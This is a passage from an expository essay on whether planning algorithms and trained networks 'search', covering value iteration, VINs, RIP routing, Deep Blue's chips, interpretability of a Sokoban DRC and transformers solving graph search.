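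Suppose the first policy on the nine-cell grid is to move up from every cell. It succeeds from C2 and C3 and gets stuck everywhere else. The first improvement changes the move from B3 to right, because C3 now has a value. The next changes the move from A3 to right, and the two after that change the moves from A2 and then A1 to down. The program has then evaluated five of the 4,096 policies, and the fifth is optimal.

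Modified policy iteration links policy iteration to value iteration through one parameter, m. The program approximates the current policy's values with m sweeps, rather than solving for them exactly, and then improves the policy. When m is 1, this is value iteration, because finding the best action in each state and then computing that action's value from the current values together make a Bellman update. As m grows, the method approaches policy iteration.

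The machine that can break down is an example of what happens in between. If the value estimates start at zero, the first policy is to wait whenever the machine is broken. The true values under that policy are 12 for a working machine and 4 for a broken one, and after m sweeps both estimates are too low by 8/2^m.

| Sweeps per policy (m) | Value when working | Value when broken | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
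| 1 (value iteration) | 8 | 0 | Pay for repairs |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | Pay for repairs |
| 5 | 11.75 | 3.75 | Pay for repairs |
| 10 | 11.992 | 3.992 | Pay for repairs |
| No limit (policy iteration) | 12 | 4 | Pay for repairs |

With no limit on m, the program evaluates the policy of always waiting, gets 12 and 4, then evaluates always paying, gets 12.4 and 5.2, and stops. It constructs two complete policies and scores each correctly, so it meets two of the main conditions on Demski's list for selection, neither of which it seemed to meet with m equal to 1.

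This range has no clear point at which search would begin. If only exact evaluation counts, then a program that runs 50 sweeps per policy is not searching, even though its values differ from the exact ones only in about the fifteenth decimal place. That can't be right if "search" is supposed to mark an important difference. If some finite number of sweeps is enough, there is no obvious reason to require ten sweeps rather than nine.

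The one better answer is to draw the line between one sweep and two. The textbook Bellman update stores the best action along with the value, so even value iteration can have a complete policy in memory at all times. But it doesn't use that policy until the end, so deleting it after every sweep would not change the values. With two or more sweeps, the program has to read the policy to carry out the second sweep, so the policy affects the computation.

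Someone who thinks search requires explicit candidates can reasonably say that it starts there. But then whether a program searches depends on a very small change: running one more quick sweep before choosing again. Even full policy iteration doesn't look much like trying things out. It never proposes a policy and then rejects it, because the old policy's values already guarantee that the new one is no worse.

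### Taking search apart

If the whole algorithms don't fall into two groups, their parts might. The alignment researcher Rubi Hudson took this approach in 2024, after comparing three methods that people call search: generating random options and keeping the best, gradient descent, and binary search, which halves the set of remaining options at every step. They start from different sets of options, keep different sets in play and change them in different ways. Hudson listed ten smaller steps that a search might contain, without claiming that the list was complete. Most of them have a counterpart in a single Bellman update, such as the update of B3 in the third sweep over the grid:

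| Hudson's step | Updating B3 |
|---|---|
| Generating options | The program takes the four moves from a fixed list |
| Evaluating them | Moving right is worth 0.81, and the other three moves are worth 0 |
| Comparing them | The program finds the largest of the four numbers |
| Eliminating some | It discards the three zeros |
| Selecting one | It keeps 0.81 |
| Merging several into one | Every plan that passes through B3 now uses the same number for what follows |
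| Modifying an option | B3's entry in the value map changes from 0 to 0.81 |
| Splitting, rearranging or reconsidering options | No counterpart |

Hudson warned that some of these steps are equivalent, so it won't always be clear which of them a system carries out. In the update of B3, for example, one can describe taking the maximum as eliminating three moves or as merging four moves into one, and the arithmetic fits both descriptions equally well.

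Having seven of the ten steps in the table does not make an algorithm a search, since computing an absolute value would also include many of them.

Hudson also tried to write a definition that covers every case. It describes a process that generates a set of options from its input, repeatedly uses the current set to produce a new one, and ends by choosing an action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. Value iteration fits this definition easily, with the value map carrying information from one round to the next. Hudson concluded that the definition was too broad to help anyone decide what to look for in a neural network, and doubted that adjusting it would help much. Hudson suggested looking instead for the smaller steps, such as evaluating or modifying options, which are easier to define.

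Hudson argues in part that a neural network has a fixed number of steps in which to produce its output, so it can't run a search of unlimited length and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics. Search and control would then both consist of heuristics, in the sense of learned rules. This goes too far for problems short enough to fit within the network's steps. Six exact sweeps find the best six-move plan on the grid, and a network with six rounds could in principle do the same without approximating anything.

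Near the end of *Selection vs Control*, Demski similarly suggests that "selection" and "control" may describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. Viewing something as selection means looking inside it for options and evaluations, while viewing it as control means asking how well its one real output does in the world. Some systems, such as a chess program, can usefully be viewed both ways. The program is a controller when we ask whether it wins the game, and a selection process when we study how it examines moves.

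Demski also argues that an efficient search contains a controller, because it has to choose which option to evaluate next and can't recover the processing time each evaluation uses. Prioritized sweeping and A* both have to make this choice. Value iteration with a fixed order avoids it by updating everything, so on this account it lacks such a controller. Demski ended the essay by admitting to still being somewhat confused about the matter.

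Ivan Vendrov had put Gauss–Jordan elimination at the far end of the scale from search, but accepted in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the scale has no sharp division. Vendrov wrote that search and control are not fundamentally different at high levels of capability, because "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control" and never considers a bad action. A* with a perfect heuristic comes close to this limit. It still examines the neighbours of each state, but it needs to follow only the right one.

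Vendrov also proposed judging the cases in between by how much of the result comes from the search itself. A network that took five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then acted would not be very search-like, because most of the result would come from whatever had set up the starting point. By this test, a robot that compares four neighbours on a finished value map is hardly searching. The test is less helpful for the sweeps that produced the map, since they start from zeros and compute all of its values.

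### States generated on demand

None of this shows that full sweeps and tree search are the same. A continuous scale can have very different ends. Vendrov granted that search is a matter of degree, but still considered depth-first search a clear example of search and a thermostat clearly not one. The third view holds only if no difference between the ends is important enough to justify using the word "search" for only one of them.

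The best candidate for such a difference is where the states come from. A full sweep needs a list of every state before it can begin. Tree search can start with only the present state and a rule for generating the next ones. *Discrete Planning* introduces its search methods on the assumption that the program discovers the graph by applying actions, so nobody has to write it out beforehand.

For a 15×15 maze this hardly matters. With up to 225 cells and four moves per cell, a sweep takes at most 900 evaluations, and twenty sweeps take at most 18,000. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions. A computer that made a billion updates per second would need over 10^23 years for one sweep, and would have to store a number for each position. A chess program that uses tree search can play well after examining a tiny fraction of these positions.

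Many problems lie between these two, and adding variables can quickly move a problem from one end towards the other. If a maze contains a switch that opens a door, the state must include the switch's setting as well as the robot's cell, so one switch doubles the number of states to 450. With fourteen switches there are about 3.7 million. Ghallab and colleagues put the practical limit for full sweeps at a few million states, and note that planning problems often have hundreds of such variables. A program that generates states on demand may still solve a maze with a hundred switches if the route to the goal involves only a few of them.

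The algorithms differ in more than speed. Some problems have dead ends, from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. If every move has a cost and there is no discount, the estimated cost of a dead end keeps rising with each sweep, so value iteration over all states never converges. LAO* and similar methods can still find a good policy if one exists that avoids the dead ends. As the estimate for a dead end rises, actions that avoid it start to look better, and the program stops updating the states that its policy no longer reaches.

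The division between methods that need all the states listed in advance and methods that don't is real, but it matches neither the search view nor the calculation view. RTDP generates states on demand and consists almost entirely of Bellman updates, so the updates can't be what keeps full sweeps from being search. Prioritized sweeping chooses carefully where to work next, as a good search does, but it normally works from a complete table of states. A tree search on the nine-cell grid is still a search even though all the cells are drawn in advance, because it could have run without the drawing.

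The same game can call for both methods. Programmers have built complete tables of results for chess endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from the final positions. For the full game, which has the same rules and differs only in having more positions, they rely on tree search.

A VIN or a gated path planning network is at the full-sweep end of this scale. It updates every cell in every round, without selecting which to update next. That suits a maze, where the map already contains every state. But the network cannot add a state that isn't on its grid, so if it searches at all, it can search only a space defined in advance.

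## Whether a purely local rule can search

A further argument that a VIN does not search is that it computes each cell's new value from a small window around that cell. On the nine-cell grid, B3 stores a single number, which doesn't show where the goal is or which route leads there. The same is true of every other cell. The system consists entirely of such cells, so, according to this argument, nothing in it searches.

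The argument infers that the grid doesn't search from the claim that no cell searches. Someone who counts comparing four moves as a small search would reject that claim. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if a system can never do what none of its parts does. The grid is a counterexample, because the sweeps find a route from A1 to C1 although no single cell does.

A defender can still argue that search is a method, not a result. That's fair, but then we have to ask what method the whole grid uses, for example whether it ever compares complete routes. Locality no longer matters to the argument, because Gauss–Jordan elimination doesn't compare complete routes either, even though it isn't restricted to neighbouring cells.

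### Routers that exchange distances

Computer networks have used a local rule of this kind since at least 1969, when it routed messages on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *Routing Information Protocol* (Hedrick, 1988) documents a later version, RIP. Each router has a table instead of a map of the network. For every destination, the table lists the estimated distance and the neighbour to which the router forwards the data. The router sends its distances to its neighbours every 30 seconds.

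If d(i,k) is the cost of the link from router i to its neighbour k, and D(k,j) is k's distance to destination j, router i computes

D(i,j) = min_k [d(i,k) + D(k,j)]

This is a Bellman update with costs and a minimum, and the method is called distributed Bellman–Ford.

Hedrick's example has four routers. The links A–B, A–C, B–C and B–D each cost 1, and the link C–D costs 10. The destination is a network attached to D, which D reaches at a cost of 1. Suppose that only D has an entry for it at first and that all the routers send their distances at the same time:

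| Round | D | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 2 via D | 11 via D | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 via D | 3 via B | 3 via B |

In the first round, C can use only the long link. In the second, it receives B's distance of 2, adds 1, and replaces 11 with 3. The tables don't change after that. Data from A now take the shortest route, through B and D. A's table contains only "3 via B" and doesn't show where B sends the data next, so the full route is recorded only in the tables taken together.

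Hedrick cites a proof that the distances become correct in finite time as long as the network doesn't change. The starting estimates can be any non-negative numbers, and the routers can send updates at different times and even lose some.

### What a distance leaves out

Now suppose the link between B and D fails. The best remaining route from A and B goes through C and over the expensive link. B notices the failure and drops its entry, but A and C still have theirs:

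| Rounds after B drops its entry | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 via B | 3 via B |
| 1 | 4 via C | 4 via A | 4 via C |
| 2 | 5 via C | 5 via A | 5 via C |
| 8 | 11 via C | 11 via A | 11 via C |
| 9 | 12 via C | 11 via D | 12 via C |

In the first round, B receives a distance of 3 from C and stores 4. C's distance depended on the link that has just failed, but B cannot detect this because the message contains only the distance, not the route. A and C likewise adopt routes through each other. The distances then rise by 1 per round until the long link becomes competitive. At one round every 30 seconds, this takes four and a half minutes.

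If the link between C and D fails as well, there is no correct distance to stop at, and the numbers keep rising. Network engineers call this counting to infinity. RIP ends the count by treating 16 as unreachable, so it can't serve networks with paths of more than 15 links.

The routers are slow because they have to get rid of outdated distances that were computed from each other, not just because their updates are local. If they cleared their tables after the first failure, they would find the new routes in two rounds. The nine-cell grid has the same weakness. If someone walls off C3 after the values settle, and the sweeps continue from the old values, the highest value on the cut-off side falls by only a tenth per sweep and never reaches the correct value of 0. A VIN avoids this by starting from zeros on every new map.

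RIP includes a partial remedy. When a router sends data for a destination through a neighbour, it reports that destination to the neighbour as unreachable. This breaks loops between two routers but not among three. In Hedrick's network, the outdated distance can still go round the triangle, appearing as 5 at B, 6 at A and 7 at C.

The Border Gateway Protocol, which connects the networks that make up the internet, has a more thorough solution. Its messages list the whole path to the destination, and a router discards any path that already includes its own network. The routers still communicate only with their neighbours, but each stores complete routes and chooses among them. So a local system can represent routes explicitly, even though a value map doesn't.

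### How far information travels in K rounds

Locality limits what a network can compute in a given number of rounds. With a 3×3 window, information moves at most one cell per round. Suppose two mazes are identical in the region that can influence the robot's cell within K rounds, but the correct first move is left in one and right in the other. After K rounds, the network must output the same move in both, however it was trained, so it gets at least one wrong.

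The limit is stricter for exact Bellman sweeps. Each update reads only the cells one move away, so K must be at least the length of the route, which is why A1 needs six sweeps.

A trained network can sometimes need fewer rounds because its window also includes cells on the other side of walls. On the nine-cell grid, everything on the map could influence A1 within two rounds. This may help explain why a small VIN beat exact value iteration with the same number of rounds on mazes where the agent drives and turns. Exact value iteration needs an extra round for each turn, even though turning doesn't change the agent's distance from the goal.

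With a window F cells wide, information can cross K(F − 1)/2 cells in K rounds. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues' GPPN with F = 11 needed only five rounds to come close to the best VIN. Tamar and colleagues also designed a hierarchical VIN, which first plans on a shrunken copy of the map, where each round carries information farther.

The GPPN's results improve gradually as its window widens, as one would expect if locality affects the speed of the computation and not its kind. If a narrow window prevented a network from searching, one would have to say at what width search becomes possible, and these results don't suggest such a point. This evidence is indirect, because accuracy doesn't reveal which algorithm a network runs, and a network with a wide window might work quite differently from one with a narrow window.

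Extra rounds of updates seem to help in some way besides carrying information farther. Among the GPPN settings that let information cross exactly 20 cells, the share of optimal four-way routes rose from 92.4% with five rounds to 97.4% with twenty.

*What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) gives more general limits. In the networks it studies, nodes repeatedly update from messages sent by their neighbours, much as the cells of a VIN do. Once the number of rounds exceeds the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes), every node can base its output on the entire graph. Loukas credits this result to Linial's work on distributed computing.

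But each node can store and send only a limited amount of information. For a graph with n nodes, a network with d rounds and w numbers per node can't solve the shortest-path problem in general unless d√w is at least about √n / log n. Below that, it can't even guarantee a route within a constant factor of the shortest length. If w is fixed and we ignore the logarithm, a graph with four times as many nodes can require twice as many rounds. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how many rounds a typical maze needs. It holds even if every node can compute any function of the information it receives, so it applies whether or not the network searches.

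### Tree search built from local operations

Local parts can add up to a search, as they did in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran a tree search on 480 special-purpose chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes how each chip generated moves with an 8×8 array of cells, one for each square of the board.

To find a capture, the cells holding the moving side's pieces send out attack signals. Empty cells pass on the signals of bishops, rooks and queens. When a signal reaches a cell holding an enemy piece, that cell responds with a priority that depends on the piece's value, and the chip picks the most valuable victim. The victim's cell then sends signals backwards along every line from which a piece could attack it, and the chip picks the least valuable attacker. The attacker and the victim make up the move.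 No cell stores a sequence of moves or compares two moves.

Deep Blue is only a partial parallel to a VIN. A separate network compares the priorities from all 64 squares, so the array doesn't rely only on communication between neighbours. Each chip also has a search control unit, which runs a form of alpha-beta search, a tree search that skips moves that can't affect the final choice. One can point to this unit as the part that conducts the search, and a VIN has no such part. But the unit is itself made of smaller parts, such as adders and state machines, built from logic gates that respond only to the signals on their own input wires. Any tree search on an electronic computer consists of local operations of this kind.

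The defender's best reply is that the argument was about access to states, not how the hardware is wired. In a VIN, each cell stands for a state of the problem and reads only neighbouring states, whereas a chess program can bring any position into the same circuits. This difference is real, but search is possible even under the tighter restriction. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) presents networks in which every cell of a maze repeatedly updates from the cells around it, with weights set by hand to run breadth-first search. This algorithm explores everything one move away, then two moves away, and so on.

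In their version, one flood spreads from the start and another from the goal. An open cell floods once a neighbouring cell has flooded, and then counts the rounds since it flooded. When the two floods meet, the network marks the meeting point as part of the path. It then marks any cell that flooded exactly one round before a marked neighbour, and repeats this until the path reaches both ends.

On the nine-cell grid, the floods from A1 and C1 would meet at B3 after three rounds, and the marks would need about three more to get back to A1. Starting from both ends halves the number of rounds, since a single flood would need six to cross the corridor and about six more to trace the path back. The effect of the goal still moves only one cell per round, so it takes six rounds to reach A1 along the corridor, as in value iteration.

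Earle and colleagues also built a depth-first search, which is closer to what people usually mean by trying things out. It follows one route until it gets stuck, then goes back to the most recent unexplored branch. A list of unexplored cells, stored across the maze, shows where to resume.

This version isn't strictly local, because the network takes a maximum over the entire maze to detect that the route is stuck and a minimum over the entire maze to find the most recent branch. Depth-first search doesn't need these operations. A marker could instead move back along the route one cell at a time, checking each cell for unexplored neighbours, though this would take more rounds.

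Loukas proves more generally that a network whose nodes communicate only with their neighbours can compute anything a Turing machine can, including any tree search. The network needs enough rounds, enough numbers per node, sufficiently powerful updates and some way to tell the nodes apart. Each node could, for example, spend the first rounds collecting a copy of the whole map from its neighbours and then run A* on it.

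A VIN can't do this because it has only one number per cell and a fixed form of update. These limits on memory and on the update rule would remain even if every cell could read the whole map. A GPPN has more memory, with 300 numbers per cell for a maze of 225 cells. But in the version that Lee and colleagues tested, each cell receives only one new number per round, so collecting the whole map in 20 or 30 rounds would be very difficult.

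## What trained planning networks actually compute

A value iteration network can run value iteration, but training may give it some other method that produces the same moves. Four signs would suggest that a trained network really runs value iteration:

- Values spread outward from the goal, a little further in each round.
- More rounds help on larger maps, where the routes are longer.
- The network contains a readable value map, with numbers that match the true values.
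- Edits to the internal values change the route as the algorithm predicts.

The edits are the most demanding test because a breadth-first flood also spreads from the goal and needs more rounds for longer routes, and a readable value map might play no part in choosing moves.

The effect of editing a value during value iteration can be predicted exactly. Suppose the values on the nine-cell grid have settled and someone changes A2's value from 0.6561 to 1. A robot at A3 will now turn back, because moving up is worth 0.9 and moving right is worth 0.729. If the program then runs more sweeps, A2's value drops by 10% each time, and after five sweeps every cell's value is correct again. A network that had stored a finished route would not recover in this way.

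### Value iteration networks with hundreds or thousands of rounds

The original VIN does badly on long routes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, tested it on 25×25 mazes where the agent drives forward or turns 90 degrees, so that some shortest routes take more than 200 moves. They trained a separate network for each number of rounds. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, by the length of the shortest route:

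| Network | Rounds | 1–60 moves | 60–130 moves | 130–230 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8 | 49.3 | 3.0 |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| VIN | 150 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPPN | 30 | 99.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 |
| GPPN | 60 | 99.1 | 28.9 | 1.3 |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9 | 77.0 | 20.7 |
| Highway VIN | 150 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 75.4 |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7 | 92.3 | 90.1 |

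The 30-round VIN reached the goal on about half of the routes that were 60 to 130 moves long, although 30 exact sweeps spread information about the goal only 30 moves from it. The network must have used something besides exact sweeps, perhaps a tendency to head towards the goal and around nearby walls.

The VIN's training failed completely at 150 rounds. The Highway VIN paper reports a clue to the cause, the entropy of the channels the maximum selected. Entropy is 0 if the maximum always selects the same channel and rises as its selections spread over more channels. For the VIN, it was 0.63 at 60 rounds, 0.07 at 150 and 0.00 at 300. In the deepest networks, then, the maximum almost always selected the same channel, so each round was little more than a weighted sum. These networks had lost the choice between channels, which distinguishes value iteration from solving the equations for one fixed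 policy.

Highway VIN changes the rounds to prevent this. It adds extra rounds that, during training, follow a randomly chosen channel at each cell instead of the best one, which sends the error signal through more of the weights. At each cell, it then keeps the larger of the resulting value and the value from the preceding ordinary round. A weighted average combines the value maps from several rounds, which gives the error signal a shorter path back. After training, the extra rounds use the best channel like all the others.

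The averaging alone wasn't enough. A VIN with ordinary skip connections, which also let the error signal bypass rounds, reached the goal on 17.5% of the longest routes with 60 rounds and on none with 300. Removing the step that discards low values also made Highway VIN perform considerably worse. This fits the theory behind the design, in which that step guarantees convergence to the optimal values whatever actions the extra rounds follow.

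Highway VIN clearly improves with more rounds, as value iteration should. The GPPN doesn't, even though it does slightly better than Highway VIN on short routes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the GPPN learns patterns suited to short routes because its design has less in common with planning. There is less evidence about Highway VIN's internal values. In a plot of one maze, its values far from the goal are higher than the VIN's, but they may not be correct.

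Wang and colleagues' 5,000-layer network, the Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN), also replaces the shared kernels, which can't represent a blocked move. It computes a separate kernel for each cell from the 3×3 patch of map around it. A softmax function then makes the kernel's weights positive and scales them to add up to one, like probabilities. Without the softmax, training broke down and the network failed on every task.

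The softmax also removes an obstacle to describing a VIN's rounds as search. Unrolling sweeps into a maximum over plans requires nonnegative weights, and the softmax ensures that DT-VIN always has them. After K rounds, its value for a cell is therefore the best expected reward over all K-move contingent policies in the decision problem that the network has constructed. The network's design is enough to show that it runs value iteration on some problem, but how closely that problem matches the maze remains open.

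DT-VIN's training also accounts for how fast the goal's effect can travel. If the shortest route has 80 moves, the training procedure scores the network's answer at regular intervals from round 80 onwards, as well as at the end. This trains the network to have the right answer once the goal's effect has had time to arrive, and to keep it in later rounds. When Wang and colleagues scored every round regardless of distance, the network did worse than with no extra scoring. The early rounds cannot yet contain the answer, so scoring them rewards guessing.

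On mazes with ordinary four-way movement, these were the percentages of runs that reached the goal, with each network's best number of rounds:

| Maze and shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, 1–100 moves | 68.4 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 100 |
| 35×35, 100–200 moves | 0 | 0.4 | 65.5 | 99.99 |
| 35×35, 200–300 moves | 0 | 0 | 54.4 | 99.8 |
| 100×100, 1–600 moves | 45.1 | 75.7 | 69.1 | 99.98 |
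| 100×100, 600–1,200 moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.6 |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88.7 |

DT-VIN did best with 600 rounds on the smaller mazes and 5,000 on the larger ones. Longer routes needed more rounds. For routes of 200 moves, 300 rounds were much better than 100, and for routes of 300 moves, 600 were much better than 300. DT-VIN's routes were nearly always the shortest possible, while Highway VIN often reached the goal by a detour.

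This is strong evidence that DT-VIN uses its rounds to carry information from the goal. It doesn't favour any of the three views, since they don't differ on what a sweep does.

### Training on settled values

Ordinary training has to store the value map from every round, so its memory use grows with the number of rounds. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoid this by training only on the settled map. If f is one round of updates, θ the network's weights and v* a map that another round leaves unchanged, then v* = f(v*, θ). Differentiating both sides shows how the settled values respond to a change in the weights:

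dv*/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂v)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

For an exact Bellman update, ∂f/∂v is γP, where P is the transition matrix under the highest-valued actions. The matrix to invert is therefore I − γP, the same matrix one inverts to compute the values of a fixed policy. The training procedure solves this linear system approximately in about 15 steps, regardless of how many rounds the network ran to reach v*.

On 49×49 mazes, a convolutional version of the GPPN trained in this way reached a near-perfect success rate with 80 rounds. Ordinary training of the same network ran out of memory. For the plain VIN, increasing the number of rounds from 30 to 80 made little difference, and Zhao and colleagues found that its values settled early. In exact value iteration, the values can't settle until the goal's effect has reached the farthest cell, so in these VINs the effect may fade before it crosses a large maze.

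This kind of training fits the calculation view, because the correct output is the solution of an equation and any method that finds the solution will do. Zhao and colleagues also tried Anderson's method, a general equation solver that combines several earlier estimates instead of using only the latest. However, their best maze planner was the convolutional GPPN, which takes no maximum over actions, so the equation it solves is not the Bellman equation.

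Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) made the most direct check for a readable value map in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*. Their network, XLVIN, contains an executor that they first trained to imitate single steps of value iteration on random decision problems and then froze. On new 8×8 mazes, they computed the true value of every position and tested how well a linear formula could recover it from the network's internal numbers. After the executor had run, the formula explained almost all the variation in the true values (an R² of about 1), though they had trained the executor to produce this match. The formula already explained about 85% before the executor ran. The part of the network that reads in the maze had therefore learned much of the answer without any planning rounds, so a readable value map doesn't prove that sweeps produced it.

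### Routes inside a Sokoban network

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a recurrent network with no built-in Bellman updates. It learns by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In a DRC, as in a GPPN, every square has its own LSTM state, which the network updates from a 3×3 window. The DRC has three such layers and runs them three times per move, giving nine rounds of updates. Unlike a GPPN, it also sends a summary of the whole board to every square, so its updates aren't strictly local.

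In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans in a DRC. Each probe was a simple classifier that made a prediction about one square from the 32 numbers that one layer held for it. One kind predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both kinds could also predict "never".

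The probes did far better than ones that read the board itself, so the network had computed something about its future moves. Letting a probe also read the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores this information at the square it concerns, as a value map does.

Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of arrows that usually connect the boxes to the targets. Most squares are predicted "never" and so have no arrow, whereas a value map would give every open cell one. The DRC represents particular routes, which are explicit candidates of the kind that value iteration lacks.

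The arrows spread step by step, and in the examples Bush and colleagues plotted, they extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, for several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The arrows then predicted more accurately what the agent later did. During training, the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared along with the arrows.

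Bush and colleagues then tested whether the arrows control the agent. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long way. At each square on the short way, they added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never", and at the start of the long way they added the pattern for the right direction. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long way. The table gives the success rates for edits to each layer, with the rates for random patterns of similar size in brackets:

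| Edited route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's path | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The arrows clearly influence behaviour, although the results varied widely between random patterns. The edits write the desired route into the network, so they don't show how it produces the arrows on its own. Value iteration would also switch to the long route if someone kept lowering the values along the short one.

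The evidence that the network evaluates and revises its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show some levels in which a short but impossible route appears and is then replaced by a longer one, and others in which the target planned for a box changes. The network may have evaluated the first route and rejected it, but pictures of selected levels can't rule out other explanations.

### How the Sokoban network extends and drops routes

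In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of the missing mechanism by reading the weights of another DRC. They inspected all 96 of its channels and identified 59 as path channels. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

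Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the path channels matter more even when the same number is erased. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different move of their choice 86.3% of the time by editing the box channels. Edits based on linear probes worked 82.5% of the time.

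The kernels that connect these channels build the routes. The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets. In each update, a kernel then copies a mark one square along its channel's direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Other kernels make the route turn by copying marks into the channel for a different direction. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it. On a 20×20 level, the routes had grown seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

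Walls add negative numbers to the path channels, which stops a route from running through the walls. The same kernels carry these negative numbers back along the route and erase its last stretch, so that a different branch can grow. In one level, a route entered a dead end, shrank back and then took the correct branch. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the route continued through the wall.

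They repeated this edit on 512 levels, at places where a negative number had appeared next to a planned square and the plan there had then collapsed. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses. These results are much better evidence that the network revises its plans than a picture of a route changing would be.

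If two routes for the same box survive, the short-term channels suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. In a level with two equally good routes, both were present at the start, but one soon eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained.

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the path channels have something in common with Q-values, because targets and walls send positive and negative numbers along the routes. But the numbers don't fall as a route gets longer, even though each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but only because that route connects first.

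Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 moves and another of 7. They edited the network's memory so that it already held all but the last two squares of each route, and the network chose the 13-move route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. Value iteration would recover from either edit and choose the 7-move route, so the DRC fails the strictest test for that algorithm. It behaves more like the breadth-first flood that Earle and colleagues built by hand, which also selects the shortest route because that route is completed first.

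The DRC is a good example of search by local updates. It represents alternative routes, extends them, abandons some that fail and keeps one, which is close to what Demski calls selection. This gives it a better claim to be searching than a VIN has, even though it takes no maximum over actions. The DRC also gives some support to the view that these algorithms don't divide into search and heuristics. Its preference for straight lines is a heuristic, in the sense of a learned rule, but the same kernels that extend the routes also encode this preference, so removing it would change the search.

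More rounds help a DRC up to a point. In the original work, Guez and colleagues found that showing the network the first board ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network trained on 10×10 boards. It could solve zigzag levels up to 15×15, but on larger boards the marks faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, as expected if those weights carry the plan. With too large a factor, the plan got stuck in a loop.

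The same kernels appeared in four more networks that started from different random weights. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including how the network switches between boxes and why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Merging reachable sets in transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can pass information directly between any two items in its input. The information doesn't have to move from neighbour to neighbour, so the network can use faster methods than sweeps of local Bellman updates.

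In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way edges and no loops. The model receives the edges in random order, along with a start and a goal, and must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. Their main models had six layers and handled graphs of up to 41 vertices.

Ordinary random graphs rarely require a model to look more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. A model trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless was almost perfect.

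To find out how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed their attention weights, which control how strongly one item influences another. They noted which changes affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. They reconstructed the computation for 2,000 inputs and found the same algorithm in almost all of them, but did not find it in an untrained model.

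In this algorithm, each vertex stores a set of vertices it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. If vertex 1 can reach vertex 3 and vertex 3 can reach vertex 5, merging their sets shows that vertex 1 can reach vertex 5. The distance covered can double in each layer. On the nine-cell grid, value iteration needs six sweeps before the goal affects A1's value, but three mergers would be enough to connect the two cells, because the reach grows from one move to two, four and then eight.

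Merging resembles value iteration in that information spreads and more layers can cover longer paths. But the sets grow from every vertex at once and record only that a path exists, not its length. The model only has to find a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal, so it never has to build a whole path.

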